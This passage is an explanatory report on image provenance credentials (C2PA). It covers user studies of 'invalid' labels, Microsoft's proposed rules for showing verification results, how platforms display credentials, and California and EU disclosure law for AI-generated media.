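The "invalid" label lowered agreement with honest posts more than with deceptive ones. People's average agreement with the true claims fell from about 3.8 out of 5 before they saw the label to about 2.6 afterwards, so on average they leaned towards disbelieving them. Agreement with the false claims fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The gap between true and false shrank from 1.1 points to less than half a point, which means the label left people worse at telling them apart.

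Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with that of the picture. Changing the design didn't solve this, as the study tried 18 versions of the icon and its wording and found no significant differences between them.

These results rest on very few pictures, and the "incomplete" label appeared on only two posts. The study also didn't test expired or revoked certificates. But Arizona's image was genuine and failed its check, so people could react similarly if a site labelled it "invalid".

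Showing nothing would avoid that harm, but people would then have to judge by eye. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* cites evidence that people can do little better than chance at telling real faces from those made by one type of image generator, and may even find the fake ones more trustworthy.

### What Microsoft would show the public

Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, has proposed showing the public only high-confidence results. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) considered a picture that an AI company had signed on its own servers, watermarked and fingerprinted. Allowing for attacks and errors, they listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get, 20 of which gave high confidence.

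| What the tool finds | Combinations | Show the public? |
|---|---|---|
| A valid manifest whose hash matches the picture | 16 | Yes |
| A missing or mismatched manifest, but a watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | 4 | Yes |
| Anything else | 40 | Preferably not |

The method in the second row can help when a picture has a broken credential. If someone has replaced the picture's manifest with one from another file, the watermark leads back to the right one. But if a social media site compresses the picture, the tool can find the old manifest but can't show that the picture is otherwise unchanged, because the hash has to match exactly.

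A matching fingerprint is never enough on its own, because fingerprints are designed to tolerate small changes, and a small change can alter what a picture means. Young and colleagues would let forensic investigators see these weaker results, since investigators can weigh them against other evidence. A tool that shows them to the public should make clear that they are less reliable.

The list has no separate entry for an expired or revoked certificate. The tool accepts a manifest only if the signer has a valid certificate and is on a trust list, so a picture with a bad certificate should fail the first test. Young and colleagues describe a forger who signs an AI image with a certificate stolen from someone's device. If the theft is reported, they want the tool to show either a message that it can't display a result or a low-security result.

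Young and colleagues are less sure how to present a genuine credential from a device with weak security. A company can guard its own signing servers, but the owner of an ordinary PC can change any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. The signature would be valid even if the manifest's statements were false. C2PA certificates now state a security level, and Young and colleagues want tools to show these credentials in a way that discourages overreliance, perhaps with a disclaimer. They don't propose a design, and they say no guidance exists yet. They also say platforms may confuse people if some show the level and others hide weaker credentials.

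A disclaimer could have the same effect as Feng's "incomplete" label, which lowered trust in honest posts by half a point. It would most harm people with cheap cameras or no internet connection, including some who record human rights abuses. Young and colleagues want researchers to test any disclaimer on users first. They also list as an open question how people respond to a feed where only some pictures have credentials.

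### What platforms display

Even valid credentials look different from one platform to another. In February 2026, Young and colleagues made an image with Microsoft Designer, which signed it. When they shared it on LinkedIn, the Content Credentials icon appeared automatically, and clicking it opened the details. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the uploader chose to add one. An expired or revoked certificate wouldn't affect a label that depends only on what the uploader says.

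None of these examples shows a failed credential. Under the C2PA display rules described earlier, a platform can leave out a manifest with an expired or revoked certificate, so a viewer might see no difference between a failed credential and no credential. Sites that check credentials don't always explain a failure either, as Horshack's forgery showed.

### What the law asks

Young and colleagues summarise the law as of January 2026, when California was still amending its AI Transparency Act, so some of these dates may have changed.

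| When | Who | What California requires |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public tool that detects the provider's content |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it where technically feasible, and show it to users |
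| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Give users the option of adding provenance data |

A 2025 amendment added the duties on platforms. Platforms will have to keep credentials where they can, so fewer should be stripped. They will then also keep credentials whose certificates later expire or are revoked.

The summary includes no rule for a credential that fails. According to the summary, platforms must disclose data that "reliably indicates" whether AI made or substantially altered something, or a camera captured it. A platform could reasonably argue that a revoked credential isn't reliable and leave it out. Young and colleagues worry that platforms will make the opposite mistake and display ordinary unsigned metadata, such as a photograph's date and location, which anyone can edit.

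Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial, as far as technically feasible. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In January 2026 the EU was still drafting a code of practice on how to comply. The summary of the EU rules doesn't mention failed credentials either.

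Certificate expiry could undermine the EU's aim. If an AI company signed its images without trusted time-stamps, their credentials would eventually fail, as Arizona's did. A site that displayed nothing when credentials failed would then show those images like any unsigned picture. A watermark would still work, because it has no certificate to expire.
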